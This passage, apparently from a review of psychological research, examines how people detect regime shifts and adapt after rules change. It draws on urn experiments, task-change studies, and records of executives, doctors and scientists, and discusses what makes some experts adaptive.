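Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), in a paper also called *Detecting Regime Shifts*, repeated the probability task with 30 people in a brain scanner and found stronger neglect. Participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were 3.7%, a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%, and a diagnosticity of 9 as if it were 3.5. Most people fell between the correct rule and complete neglect, on average closer to complete neglect. Those who paid little attention to the chance of a switch were no more likely than others to pay little attention to diagnosticity, so a person may judge the reliability of signals well and still misjudge how often conditions change.

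The scans suggest a similar division. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, varied with people's reported probability of a switch. A network of frontal and parietal regions responded to the strength of the evidence, meaning the colour of the ball weighted by its diagnosticity. People whose frontal and parietal activity varied more with diagnosticity when a blue ball appeared also relied more on diagnosticity in their answers. The corresponding link for the transition probability was in the ventromedial region. Wang and colleagues ran control tasks on sixty other people to rule out effects of estimating a probability or pressing buttons. But the links between brain and behaviour rest on about thirty people, and the one for transition probability only just reached statistical significance.

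In comments published by eLife, one reviewer of the final version of Wang, Wu and Wu's *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* accepted the pattern but doubted the explanation. The reviewer suggested that people may pull every value of q towards the average they have met in the experiment, which would also raise 1% and lower 10%. They may also ignore the figures on the screen, discount extreme ones, or shade their reported probabilities towards 50%. The reviewer added that people are notoriously poor at reasoning with numerical probabilities, so the format of the task may partly explain the pattern.

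Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 experiments had already dealt with most of this. The series with matched answers are evidence against shading towards 50%, since the right answers were all near 50% already. But a pull towards the average could still explain the errors on those series, because a person who mentally moved every q and d towards the middle would make the same ones.

The reviewer suggested checking the pull towards the average against data with a different average. The average chance of a switch was about 9% in the first 2005 experiment and about 5% in the later scanner experiment. Participants treated a 10% chance as 7.1% in the 2005 experiment and 6.5% in the scanner, and a 5% chance as 5.8% in the 2005 experiment and 5.2% in the scanner. Both differences are in the direction a pull would produce, but they are too small, and the groups too different, to decide the question.

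George Wu co-wrote both studies, so the scanner study is not a fully independent replication. Other researchers have reported similar patterns in demand forecasting and pricing decisions. The finding that people distinguish too little between settings is therefore better supported than any one explanation for it.

### Which conditions let people learn

The 2005 participants faced new values of q and d in every series, so they had little chance to get used to any of them. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students twenty series with the same values throughout. After every series the students saw which urn had produced each ball.

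Practice helped little overall. The students earned $11.05 on average, compared with $12.95 for the rule and $8 for a constant answer of 50%. Li and colleagues measured each student's earnings against the rule's and found that 131 of the 240 improved over time, about as many as expected by chance. Students clearly improved only with the 90/10 urns, and only when the chance of a switch was 2%, 5% or 10%. In the last four series, they still overreacted and underreacted broadly where predicted.

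Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistent the feedback is. They approximate a person's behaviour with an estimate that moves by one fixed amount after each blue ball and by another after each red ball. The best amount to add after a blue ball is about 5 points with the noisiest urns and a 2% chance of a switch, and 58 points with the most precise urns and a 20% chance. Someone who adds 25 points in both settings overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second.

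They then tested how well the amounts that worked best in hindsight for one series would have worked on the other series in the same setting. The best amounts for one series with 90/10 urns and a 2% chance of a switch earned an average of 76 cents out of a possible 80 on the other series, and never less than 48. In one series with 75/25 urns and a 10% chance, the switch came early, and the best amounts raised the estimate after every ball, including red ones. On the other series, those amounts earned 22 cents on average and lost 64 cents in the worst case, so a student who learned from that series to raise the estimate after every ball would have done worse afterwards.

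Feedback within a series can also mislead. In a 2013 draft of the study, Li, Massey and Wu measured how often a red ball came straight after a new blue one. With 60/40 urns, the red ball is only weak evidence that the blue one was a false alarm, because red follows blue 40% of the time even after the switch. With 90/10 urns this happens only 10% of the time, so the next ball is a much better check on the last judgement.

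Across the twelve settings, people learned more where feedback was consistent, but they also earned more there, and Li and colleagues say that another experiment would have to separate the two. They suggest that organisations could make people wait before reacting to a sign of change. That would suit a stable, noisy setting, but people already react too little in an unstable setting with clear signals, and waiting would slow them further.

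### What a long stable career does to the estimate

Most participants in these experiments were students, and none were experts working in a field that changed. All of them could read q and d from a screen. The conclusions about experts below are inferences from the rule and from the students' errors.

The river forecaster at the bridge has seen sixty heavy storms in twenty years and no change in the river. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from such a record, divides the number of changes plus one by the number of storms plus two, which gives 1/62, or 1.6% per storm. Suppose also that fallen trees jam the channel in one heavy storm out of fifty. Then the dam closes, and 100 mm of rain brings the river to 3 m where she expected 6 m. This reading is about fifty times as likely under the new regime as under the old one, where only a jam could explain it. If she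 starts from the 1.6% estimate, she is now 45% sure that the river has changed permanently. A second reading of 3 m makes her 98% sure, provided that the same jam could not have caused both.

A colleague on a river that engineers often alter, where q is 10%, would be 85% sure after the first storm that conditions had changed. Long stability delays the first forecaster by only one storm because the evidence is so clear.

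Weak evidence makes the delay longer. After 5 mm of rain, the predictions of the old and new rules differ by only 0.15 m, which is half the usual scatter, and a reading on the low side is about one and a half times as likely under the new rule. With only such readings, the colleague needs four low ones in a row before a lasting change becomes more likely than not, and the forecaster with the stable record needs eight. A long stable career should therefore delay recognition of a change most in fields where each piece of evidence is weak.

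Her low estimate of q is reasonable. If she assumed 10% on a quiet river, she would be 85% sure of a lasting change after every jam, and nearly always wrong. Her estimate is about right until the dam closes, and she cannot tell from her own records that it is about to become wrong. Lenders who believed that house prices would not fall relied on the same kind of estimate.

The experiments suggest that stability delays experts' recognition of change less than the rule implies. Participants treated small values of q as larger than they were. If experts do the same, their typical error in a field with rare changes and noisy evidence is a false alarm. But experts learn the rate of change over decades instead of reading it from a screen, so they may take it more seriously. If the reviewer is right that people pull q towards the average they have met, experts who have seen almost no change in their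 careers would estimate q too low once changes became frequent. The urn experiments cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

People underreacted most when change was frequent and signals were clear. This suggests that experts are most at risk of underreacting when their field moves from decades of stability to rapid change and the evidence of change is plain, because they would still expect change to be rare, as it had been in their experience.

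### What the urns leave out

Massey and Wu told their participants the values of q and d, but they acknowledge that people do not know these values in most real situations. An investor cannot look up the chance that a market will change this year, or easily estimate it from a record with few or no changes. Li and colleagues add that feedback outside the laboratory tends to be late and ambiguous. Most of their students did not learn even with clear feedback after each of twenty series, and an expert who meets one or two structural breaks in a career gets far less practice.

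Massey and Wu also suggest that a person with a stake in the old regime, such as a shopkeeper facing online competitors, may be slower to accept a change than someone who profits from it. Changing course costs money, so it can be reasonable to wait for a higher probability of change than the 50% that was enough in the prediction task.

Participants in the urn task also knew that the new regime would bring mostly blue balls. They needed to know this to calculate d, which compares how likely a signal is under the new regime with how likely it is under the old. A forecaster who has not heard about the dam knows how rare a reading of 3 m is on the old river, but to judge how strongly it suggests a change, she also needs some idea of how the river might behave if it had changed.

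If she understands why her rule works, she can think of a few lasting changes that would halve the height of a flood, such as a dam. She would then expect a reading of 3 m if conditions had changed, and the calculation gives a 45% probability that they have. If she knows only which heights go with which rainfalls, a change could mean almost anything, and she might give a reading near 3 m a one in ten chance under an unknown new regime. The same storm then leaves her only 8% sure that anything has changed.

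## How far performance falls after a change and how fast it recovers

People who recognise a change of regime still have to regain the skill it damaged. A river forecaster who is sure that the river has changed, for example, still has to learn its new slope. The transition loss is the drop in performance right after the change, and recovery is the rate of improvement that follows. A person can do badly on one and well on the other, so whether experts "cope worse" with change has to be asked separately for each.

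### Changing the rules partway through

Psychologists use task-change experiments to measure how far performance falls and how fast it recovers. Participants practise a simulation, then continue after its rules change without warning. In *Adaptability to changing task contexts* (LePine, Colquitt and Erez, 2000), 73 undergraduates made 75 decisions in a three-hour computer simulation. The rules that determined the right decision changed without notice after the 25th and 50th problems.

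A more recent version makes it easier to see what people lose. Stasielowicz (2024), in *The importance of change communication and state motivation when adapting to changes*, asked people online to imagine that they were training to recommend shares to bank clients. They saw a company's credit rating and its profit, each on a scale from 1 to 4, and estimated the potential of its share price from 0 to 30. They received feedback after every answer. Each block of trials contained all 16 combinations of rating and profit, and there were six blocks. In the first three blocks the right answer was

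potential = 4 × rating + 6 × profit − 10

and in the last three it was

potential = 7 × rating + 3 × profit − 10

Participants never saw either formula. A company with a rating of 2 and a profit of 4 was worth 22 before the change and 16 after it.

Someone who had learned the first formula perfectly and kept using it would be wrong by three points for every point of difference between rating and profit, an average error of 3.75 points over the 16 companies. The two formulas agree for the four companies whose rating and profit are equal, so feedback on those companies would keep confirming the old rule. The old rule is still much better than no rule, because a high rating and a high profit are still good signs. A person who answered 15 every time would be wrong by 7.25 points on average.

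Stasielowicz divided 300 people into three groups. One received no information about a change. Another read at the start that a stock market crash could change the importance of the two indicators. The last group read the same warning and, right after the third block, a message that the market had changed and the importance of the indicators would change. The table gives each group's average error.

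| Average error in points | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 (new formula) | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.07 | 2.25 | 1.74 | 3.34 | 2.52 | 2.20 |
| Warning at the start | 3.12 | 2.31 | 1.71 | 3.18 | 2.41 | 2.27 |
| Warning at the start and message at the change | 3.27 | 2.48 | 1.75 | 2.85 | 2.05 | 2.04 |

The group with no information did slightly worse in the fourth block than in the first, when its members were beginners. It also did worse in the fifth block than in the second, and in the sixth than in the third. Three blocks of practice with the old formula gave these people no visible advantage with the new one.

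The comparison is somewhat biased against the later blocks. Stasielowicz excluded 71 people who had failed to improve during the first three blocks, which makes the original learning look faster than it was for the whole group, and he could not apply the same filter to the relearning. The participants' motivation also declined during the task. Even so, it is striking that they needed about as long to learn the new weights as the old ones, although they already knew which two cues mattered and in which direction.

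### Separating the fall from the recovery

To measure the loss and the recovery separately, researchers fit a discontinuous growth model, a line that may jump and change its slope at the moment of the change:

performance = start + slope × time + drop + change in slope × time since the change

The last two terms are zero before the change. Each person gets their own four values, so a researcher can test whether, for example, people with high test scores tend to have larger drops.

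The bridge experts stayed ahead of the novices under altered rules, but how long that lead lasts depends on how fast each group recovers. Suppose an expert scores 90 and a novice 60. After a change, the expert falls to 55 and then gains 2 points a session, while the novice falls to 50 and gains 3. If those rates hold, the novice catches up after five sessions.

| Sessions after the change | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
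|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 55 | 57 | 61 | 65 | 75 |
| Novice | 50 | 53 | 59 | 65 | 80 |

The expert has lost 35 points and the novice only 10, and the expert is recovering more slowly, but the expert still performs better for the first four sessions after the change. Their scores are equal after five sessions, and then the novice leads. By the tenth session, their total scores since the change are equal. Someone who needs the work done soon should therefore choose the expert. If the rules change again within five sessions, the novice never gets ahead.

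Straight lines overstate later improvement, because gains usually shrink as people approach the limit of what they can learn. In this example, a straight line would put the novice above the expert's old score of 90 after fourteen sessions, which few novices would achieve. The expert's slower gains might also speed up once the old habit was gone.

The size of the drop depends on whether the researcher measures it from the last score before the change or from the score the old trend predicted. If the novice had been gaining 1 point a session and fell from 60 to 50, the drop is 10 points from the last score and 11 from the trend. Stasielowicz measured from the last score. The recovery term measures the change in slope, so it can be the same for people who are now improving at different rates. The novice's slope rose from 1 to 3, and the slope of an expert who had stopped improving rose from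 0 to 2, so the model gives both the same change of 2.

In the share-price task, the average error across all three groups rose by 1.40 points at the change. On the fitted curve, it fell by 0.76 points by the next block but only another 0.18 by the one after that. About a third of the increase remained when the experiment ended.

The message at the moment of the change reduced the transition loss. Error rose by an estimated 1.56 points in the group with no information and by about 0.50 points less in the group that received the message, with a plausible range of 0.23 to 0.76 for the difference. The general warning at the start made little difference on its own. Neither form of information clearly affected the rate of recovery. Stasielowicz reports that the advantage of the message largely persisted, though it shrank from about half a point in the fourth and fifth blocks to 0.16 in the sixth.

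An earlier experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, which Stasielowicz describes, suggests that the content of the message matters. They told participants in a share-picking task that they were moving to another country's stock market and that the environments could differ, but this did not substantially affect participants' strategies. Stasielowicz's message identified which part of participants' knowledge was out of date, the importance of the two indicators, but didn't give the new weights. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the content of the messages is only a likely explanation for the different results. Noticing a change was not enough on its own, since 84% of the group given no information said afterwards that they had noticed one, and that group had the largest loss.

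In some work, only performance in the first moments after a change matters, because people don't have several sessions in which to recover. Walkowiak's (2020) thesis on air traffic control, *Dynamic performance*, begins with the collision of a passenger jet and a cargo plane above Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, which killed all 71 people on board. The controller was working alone, had an unexpected delayed flight to handle, and was using a fallback radar system without the usual optical collision warning. The passenger jet's crew followed his instructions and ignored the contrary advice of the on-board collision-avoidance system, which was relatively new and had incomplete and partly contradictory rules for its use. Most of the difficulties that night were temporary, so they were not a change of regime, but the collision-avoidance system was a lasting change because it gave crews a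 second source of instructions.

### Whether abler people lose more

General mental ability, which intelligence tests measure, predicts how quickly people learn most tasks. In the experiment by LePine and colleagues, students with higher ability made better decisions before the rules changed, and the effect of ability became stronger afterwards.

Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General mental ability and two types of adaptation*, got a different result when they applied the growth model to another complex decision task. People with higher general mental ability had a larger transition loss, and there was no evidence that they recovered faster or more slowly than others.

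The two findings concern different outcomes, so both could be true of the same people. LePine and his colleagues related ability to how well people performed in each phase, while Lang and Bliese related it to how far people's performance fell. Suppose two groups both start at 50 points. During practice, the abler group climbs steadily to 90 and the other to 70, so the average gap over the whole phase is 10 points. At the change, the abler group falls by 20 to 70 and the other falls by 15 to 55, which leaves a gap of 15 points. The abler group has lost more, and if both groups then recover at the same speed, ability also makes more difference after the change than it did on average before it. We don't know whether this happened in the 2000 experiment.

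It also suggests that abler people lost more because they had learned more about the old rules, which no longer applied. If a change made all practice worthless, everyone would fall to the beginner's level, so the best performer would fall furthest. A large loss would then reflect how much a person had learned and would not be evidence of rigidity.

The effects of personality are harder to explain this way. In the 2000 experiment, openness to experience and conscientiousness made no difference before the change, but afterwards people high in openness did better and people high in conscientiousness did worse. The researchers had expected openness to help but had not expected conscientiousness to hurt. They traced the harm to the part of conscientiousness that concerns order, dutifulness and deliberation, not the part that concerns competence and striving for achievement. Orderly, dutiful people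 may keep to a rule for longer after it has stopped working, which would be a disadvantage only when rules change.

LePine (2003), in *Team adaptation and postchange performance*, found the same pattern in 73 teams. After an unforeseen change, teams did better if their members were higher in ability, openness and achievement and lower in dependability. The better teams adapted their members' roles more effectively. This agreement makes the dependability finding more credible, though LePine worked on both studies.

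The later paper *General Mental Ability and Goal Type* uses the idea of choking, or performing worse than expected, to argue that the effect of ability depends on the kind of goal people are pursuing. It adds that this relationship may change as people gain experience of unexpected changes. If so, results from people who meet one surprise in one afternoon may not apply to those who meet surprises regularly.

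The kind of practice also affects how far performance falls. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* describes an experiment in which some participants switched to another version of a task after five rounds. In the analysis of the switch, which covered 232 people, those who switched tended to score worse than those who stayed. The disadvantage was greatest for people who moved from a consistent version to an inconsistent one, as the theories of automatisation would predict. That move is also the closest laboratory equivalent to Hatano and Inagaki's gardener leaving the automatic greenhouse.

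Most of these participants had practised for a few hours at most, so their results show what happens to a recently learned skill, and intelligence is not the same as expertise. Doctors and executives have practised for decades, but researchers cannot change the rules of medicine or business when they choose. The evidence about such people therefore comes from records of their performance, and any decline in those records has at least four possible explanations. People may know about the new conditions but keep to the old method (rigidity). They may never have learned the new facts (outdated knowledge). Those who stay in a job, or change it, may differ from the others to begin with (selection). Or people may just be getting older.

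### Successful firms and long-serving executives

The American government deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980. Until then, federal agencies had controlled which routes a company could serve and what it could charge. The change was lasting, abrupt and public. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) examined both industries over ten years. Firms that had been more successful were more likely to keep their old strategies after deregulation, and their performance declined as a result.

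Outdated knowledge of the rules is an unlikely explanation, since no airline could have missed the new law. But an airline's strategy includes its aircraft, contracts and routes, which are expensive to replace, so a successful firm might keep its strategy for reasons unrelated to its managers' thinking. Some firms had also done well before deregulation partly through luck, and their results would tend to fall back towards the average whatever they did. If those firms also kept their strategies, keeping a strategy would look more harmful than it was.

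The researchers also ran a laboratory study, in which owning a fleet of aircraft could not explain why people kept their strategy. They traced harmful persistence to greater satisfaction with past performance, more confidence in the current strategy, higher goals, and less effort to seek information from critics. This makes the case for rigidity stronger than the company records alone could. The mechanism also differs from the Einstellung effect, because successful decision makers looked less for reasons to change, whereas the chess players were looking for the shorter mate and still missed it.

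Henderson, Miller and Hambrick (2006), in *How Quickly Do CEOs Become Obsolete?*, compared 98 chief executives in branded foods, a relatively stable industry, with 228 in the computer industry, which changed faster. In foods, company performance improved steadily the longer an executive stayed, and declined only among the few who served more than 10 to 15 years. In computers, company performance was highest when an executive started and declined steadily from then on.

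Age is a poor explanation for the decline in computers, because food executives age just as much over ten years in office, yet their performance rose. Boards tend to dismiss executives who do badly, so those with long tenures should be the better ones, and this selection would hide a decline in computers instead of creating it. A different kind of selection could create a decline if boards in fast-moving industries replace their chief executive when results are at their worst, because the new executive's early results would then include a recovery that might have happened anyway.

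Henderson and his colleagues inferred that the computer executives' knowledge of the industry went out of date faster than they could learn. This fits the results well, but the study measured company performance, not what the executives believed. An executive who had stopped learning and one who knew the facts but kept to an old plan would produce the same decline. The computer industry also changed repeatedly, like the river whose dam operators reset the gates every year, so a chief executive there may face a new transition loss before recovering from the last one.

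### Doctors' years in practice

Recommended treatments in medicine change often, and researchers can compare what a doctor does with what current guidelines advise. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 such comparisons in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*. In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome measured, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes. Thirteen showed no association between experience and performance, and in two, performance rose with experience and then fell. In the remaining two, doctors with more experience did better on at least one outcome.

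The review counted the direction of each result, so it does not show how much worse the experienced doctors were. It also did not follow doctors through a particular change of treatment. A doctor with thirty years in practice is older than one with five and also trained in a different era, and these comparisons cannot fully separate the effects of age and training. Outdated knowledge is the simplest explanation when the outcome is a test of current facts or adherence to a recent guideline. But rigidity can lead to similar errors, as it did when accountants misapplied a new tax law they had just read.

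Patient deaths give a better idea of the size of the problem. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) analysed 736,537 admissions under 18,854 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in caring for hospital inpatients. After adjustment for differences between patients, 10.8% of those treated by doctors under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 12.1% for doctors aged 60 or over, or about one additional death for every 77 patients. Work schedules largely determine which hospitalist a patient gets, so it is less likely that the older doctors had sicker patients.

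Among doctors who treated many patients, however, the death rate was not associated with the doctor's age. If age alone caused the decline, it should have appeared in this group too. Frequent practice may keep a doctor's knowledge up to date, but older doctors whose abilities have declined may also take on fewer patients, which could produce the same result. Which explanation is right matters little to someone choosing a doctor, but it matters a great deal to a hospital deciding whether to give older doctors more patients, since more work would help only if practice were the cause.

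### Scientists who move and fields that speed up

When a scientist changes topic, the effect on their knowledge may be similar to that of a regime change, even though the environment stays the same, because much of what they know doesn't apply to the new problem. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers had moved across millions of papers and patents by comparing the journals cited in new work with those cited in the researchers' earlier work.

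The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. Among papers with the smallest moves, 7.4% were in the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of papers with the largest moves. This drop in impact has grown over the past five decades and appears at every career stage.

The penalty might reflect selection, since scientists may leave a topic because their work there is going badly. The researchers therefore looked at events that pushed or pulled scientists into new areas. For example, when a journal retracts a paper, scientists who built on it have a reason to move that is unrelated to their own record. The COVID-19 pandemic drew many more into a new subject. Penalties appeared in these cases too, which makes selection a less convincing explanation.

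What remains is mostly a lack of relevant knowledge, and perhaps of relevant contacts. Citations depend partly on whether people in a field know an author, so a newcomer's paper may receive fewer than an equally good one by an insider. The comparison also measures transition loss better than recovery, because it counts papers by distance moved and does not follow individual scientists over time. A scientist whose first paper on a new topic does poorly may do excellent work there five years later.

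*Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) studies mathematicians whose field changed, comparing specialists in a narrow area with generalists who worked across several. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely cut off from the West and were ahead in only some areas of theoretical mathematics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, their results became widely available, and the pace of change rose in the areas where they had been ahead.

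Generalists did better where change was slow, and specialists did better where it sped up. Specialists also became more desirable as collaborators in the faster areas. The collapse had causes outside mathematics, so it is unlikely that the result arose because talented specialists chose fields that were about to accelerate. A simple theory of rigid experts would predict the opposite result.

Mathematics and the computer industry both changed quickly, but the mathematicians probably fared differently from the computer executives because new work added to what they knew without making any of it false. A theorem proved in 1970 was still true after the Soviet results arrived, and someone who knew the area deeply could understand the new work sooner than an outsider. But a computer executive's view of what customers wanted in 1970 could be wrong by 1980.

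## What makes some experts adaptive

The computer executives and the mathematicians fared differently partly because their fields changed in different ways. Differences between fields do not explain why two people in the same field with equally good records cope differently with the same change. Researchers offer several explanations, and each predicts that adaptive experts will do well after some changes and poorly after others.

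Hatano and Inagaki attributed adaptive expertise to understanding why a procedure works. Rand Spiro, Paul Feltovich and colleagues (1992) put more weight on variety. Their cognitive flexibility theory holds that people can apply knowledge widely only if they have met it in many kinds of case. Some researchers who study managers emphasise knowing when to leave a habit and deliberately search for alternatives. Some educational psychologists think adaptive experts have practised working out their own methods as well as using the ones they were taught.

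| Source of adaptiveness | Should help most when | Should help least when |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding why a procedure works | the change alters one part of a system that otherwise works as before | the change makes the expert's model of the system false |
| Varied cases | the new conditions resemble some case the expert has met | the new conditions lie outside all of them |
| Leaving habit for deliberate search | the expert has time to look for a better method | the expert must act at once, or the surprise was only noise |
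| Practice at working out methods | the new conditions offer something to learn from, such as feedback or colleagues | the expert gets no feedback |

The explanations overlap, but they differ on a case like the dam. If Hatano and Inagaki are right, a river forecaster who has worked at only one bridge but knows why the water rises should adapt quickly. Cognitive flexibility theory would predict faster adaptation from a colleague who has worked on ten rivers, some of them dammed.

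### Efficiency and innovation

*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) describes expertise on two scales, rather than on a single scale from routine to adaptive where every gain in flexibility would reduce speed. Efficiency is the ability to find and apply the right knowledge quickly and accurately. Patients are checking for it when they ask a surgeon how many times she has performed an operation successfully. Innovation is the ability to rearrange one's thinking or surroundings to deal with a new kind of problem, which often means giving up whatever is fastest at the moment. Adaptive experts are high on both scales, while routine experts are high only on efficiency.

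Efficiency can support innovation, because people have more attention for the new parts of a problem when the other parts are already routine. Schwartz and colleagues therefore doubt that schools can teach flexibility as a separate subject. General problem-solving methods are too weak for most real problems without knowledge of the field, and the methods taught in creative thinking courses often become routines themselves.

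Efficiency becomes a hindrance when the first answer to come to mind is wrong. Sam Wineburg (1998) asked college students and historians who specialised in other areas, such as Asian history, to interpret complex decisions by Abraham Lincoln. The students confidently relied on assumptions from their own time. The historians recognised that their first ideas were modern ones, resisted them, and used the materials Wineburg provided to find out what they needed to know. They presumably had the same first thoughts as the students, so their advantage lay in being more willing to question those thoughts.

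Schwartz and colleagues suggest that training should raise efficiency and innovation together. They call the path between too much drill and too much free invention the "optimal adaptability corridor" and describe it as hypothetical. Some evidence for it comes from children who learned to add fractions over three days, half with pie wedges and half with equal-sized tiles. A pie with a wedge missing already looks like part of a whole, but the children with tiles had to work out that idea themselves. Each day the children also tried the same kinds of problem with unfamiliar materials, such as beans. The pie group was more efficient at first, but its progress was unstable. When a child in that group got both the answer and the arrangement of the pieces right, the child got both wrong the next day more than half the time. In the tile group, fewer than 15% slipped back.

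On this evidence, they tentatively claim that early invention matters most for beginners. *Routine Expertise, Adaptive Expertise, and Task and Environmental Influences* (Bohle Carbonell and Dailey-Hebert, 2021) uses the same corridor to give nearly the opposite advice, that learners need some expertise before the task changes, or they become frustrated. If the changes come too late, learners struggle because their knowledge is tied to uniform situations. A study of engineering students by Martin, Petrosino and colleagues (2006) fits this view better. In the first half of a course, students improved on factual questions and put more effort into novel problems, but their solutions to novel problems became more accurate only in the second half. However, the course was taught in only one order, so the study cannot show what a different order would have done, and three days of work on fractions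 is weak evidence about a whole career.

In *Can We Assess Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer?*, Rebello objects that the model does not adequately reflect the challenges students face when they solve problems. One example is textbook physics exercises, which teachers may regard as routine. An exercise that is routine for a teacher can be new to a student, so researchers cannot place a task on either scale without knowing who is doing it. A person's score likewise depends on the task. This weakness matters more for experts, because if researchers call an expert innovative for coping with a change, the model cannot also explain why she coped. To explain that, they would have to measure her innovation beforehand with a different task.

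### A test that lets people learn

Tests of whether learning carries over to new situations usually give people a new problem to solve using only what they already know. Schwartz and colleagues call this sequestered problem solving, because people work alone, with no other sources of information and no chance to try an answer and revise it. They argue that these tests miss the many people who cannot solve a new problem at once but are well prepared to learn how.

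Suppose that, just after the dam closes, a tester asks the two river forecasters, who have identical records, how high the river will be after 100 mm of rain. The one who has only memorised heights says 6 m, and the one who understands the runoff can say only that it will be below 6 m. The answer is 3 m, so both fail this sequestered test. The tester then shows them a single reading from the new regime, 2 m after 50 mm of rain, and asks again. The first forecaster sees that this is 1.5 m lower than the old height for 50 mm, subtracts 1.5 m from his old figure for 100 mm, and says 4.5 m. The second knows that the river still stands at 1 m without rain, so she works out that 50 mm added 1 m and 100 mm will add 2 m, and says 3 m.

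A test of this second kind measures preparation for future learning. The phrase comes from *Rethinking Transfer*, a 1999 review by Bransford and Schwartz, but the idea appeared earlier in research on practical skills. People who switch word processors often do worse at first because of their old habits, and they benefit from their experience only after several trials. A single test on the first day would measure the initial loss but miss the recovery.

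Kay Burgess compared the two approaches by asking fifth-graders and college students to plan the recovery of bald eagles in their state. None of them had studied the subject, and both groups' plans were unworkable. When she asked what they wanted to know, the fifth-graders asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the college students asked what kinds of ecosystem support eagles and what had caused the decline. Burgess did not have time to let anyone learn the answers, so the study shows that the college students asked better questions, but it is an inference that they would also have learned better.

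Two later experiments did give people something to learn from. Schwartz and Bransford (1998) taught undergraduates theories of memory. Some students looked for patterns in simplified data from classic experiments, while others read and summarised a chapter about the same experiments. A few days later both groups heard the same lecture. A third group analysed the data twice and heard no lecture. About a week after the lecture, all three groups read about a new experiment and tried to predict its results. The students who had analysed data and then heard the lecture made more than twice as many correct predictions as either of the other groups. They did no better than the summarisers on a true-or-false test of facts, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

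Schwartz and Martin (2004) compared the two kinds of test in 15 ninth-grade classes. Students had to decide which of two records was more impressive, one in the high jump or one in the javelin, which requires a way to compare scores from different distributions. Some students spent about half an hour trying to invent a method, and none found a general one. The others learned a method from the teacher and practised it. The final test included a problem that required a related method, and half of each group saw a worked example of that method earlier in the test. Students who had tried to invent a method and then saw the example solved the problem about twice as often as the other three groups. Without the example, they did no better than students who had been taught a method. The example made no difference for the taught students, although nearly everyone who received it followed its steps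 correctly.

The benefit can last for months. In a study by Biswas and colleagues (2004), fifth-graders learned about a pond's oxygen cycle, either by teaching a computer character called Betty or by working with a computer tutor that corrected their mistakes. The tutored children made faster progress at first. Two months later, all of the children had to learn the nitrogen cycle without help, and those who had taught Betty produced better accounts of it. The children who had also had a coach to advise them on teaching and using sources did best.

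Schwartz and colleagues also cite a comparison between high-school students and students at leading universities. After a few hours of inventing measures of consistency and hearing a lecture, 34% of the high-school students could devise a way to measure how two quantities vary together, which nobody had taught them. Only 12% of the university students could, though they had just finished a semester of statistics. The groups differed in many ways besides their teaching, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons.

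All of these learners were beginners, so none had decades of habit to overcome. Wineburg's historians come closest to practicing experts, but they were working outside their own specialty in a subject that had not changed. The experiments show that a test can miss a person's readiness to learn, but not that this readiness protects experts when their own field changes.

### Consultants in a restaurant

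In *Deep Processing and Expertise* (1997), Susan Barnett and Barbara Koslowski interviewed restaurant managers, business consultants, professors of philosophy and social science, and undergraduates from outside business. They asked each person "what if" questions about how an imaginary restaurant should respond to a series of business challenges. They scored the answers and the reasoning behind them, especially how far people reasoned from causes.

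The consultants gave better answers than the managers and used more causal reasoning, although they had no direct experience of restaurants. Barnett and Koslowski suggest this is because consultants see many businesses, which differ in ways that matter to theory, whereas a manager may see the same business every day. The professors had no business experience but did better than the undergraduates, which the researchers attribute mainly to the professors' practice in reasoning about loosely defined questions of cause and effect.

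Their fuller paper, *Adaptive expertise* (2002), compared consultants, managers and undergraduates and found that the consultants' advantage came from work experience, not education. According to Bohle Carbonell and colleagues, theoretical reasoning explained the link between consulting experience and good answers. The test statistics they report imply that consulting experience accounted for about 13% of the differences in performance and theoretical reasoning for about 32%. The analysis covered only about thirty people, and the result for consulting experience barely reached statistical significance.

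Consulting firms may hire people who already reason this way, so the variety of their work may not be the cause. The interview format probably also helped the consultants, whose job is to answer open-ended questions about other people's businesses, which managers rarely do. The study measured only interview answers, not whether a consultant could have run the restaurant. Still, the consultants gave better answers than the managers, which suggests that long experience of restaurants is not enough.

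The 1997 report gives some reason to doubt that such people would cope well with a change of regime. On questions about rare situations, such as the outbreak of war, the consultants' causal reasoning declined more than that of the other groups. Barnett and Koslowski concluded that people who can reason deeply do so only when the relevant causes were also part of their past experience. Causal reasoning still led to better answers on the rare questions, but the consultants used it less there. The report does not give the figures, so the consultants may still have used it more than the other groups. But the larger drop suggests that an advantage from varied cases shrinks when conditions move outside them, as the theory of variety would predict.

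### Training with varied cases

According to Whole School SEND's *Adaptive Skill* (2021), a commentary for teachers, Spiro and Feltovich argued that people learning complicated subjects have a "reductive tendency" to treat a changing, interconnected system as if it were fixed and its parts separate. Once a misconception has formed, people protect it with what Feltovich and colleagues called knowledge shields, arguments that explain away evidence against it. In their view, correcting the errors afterwards is not enough, and teachers should present the complexity from the start, through several concepts and many cases, so that learners can later combine pieces of knowledge to fit a case that none of their lessons covered.

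Experience outside the classroom seems to help only a little. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues found two studies in which employees who had lived through unpredictable change were rated as more adaptive, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.16, each accounting for less than 3% of the differences in ratings. Experience of emergencies and of stress had no clear link to the ratings. Experience of learning new things had slightly higher correlations, 0.23 and 0.24. The ratings came from supervisors, who may have given interesting assignments to people they already thought adaptable.

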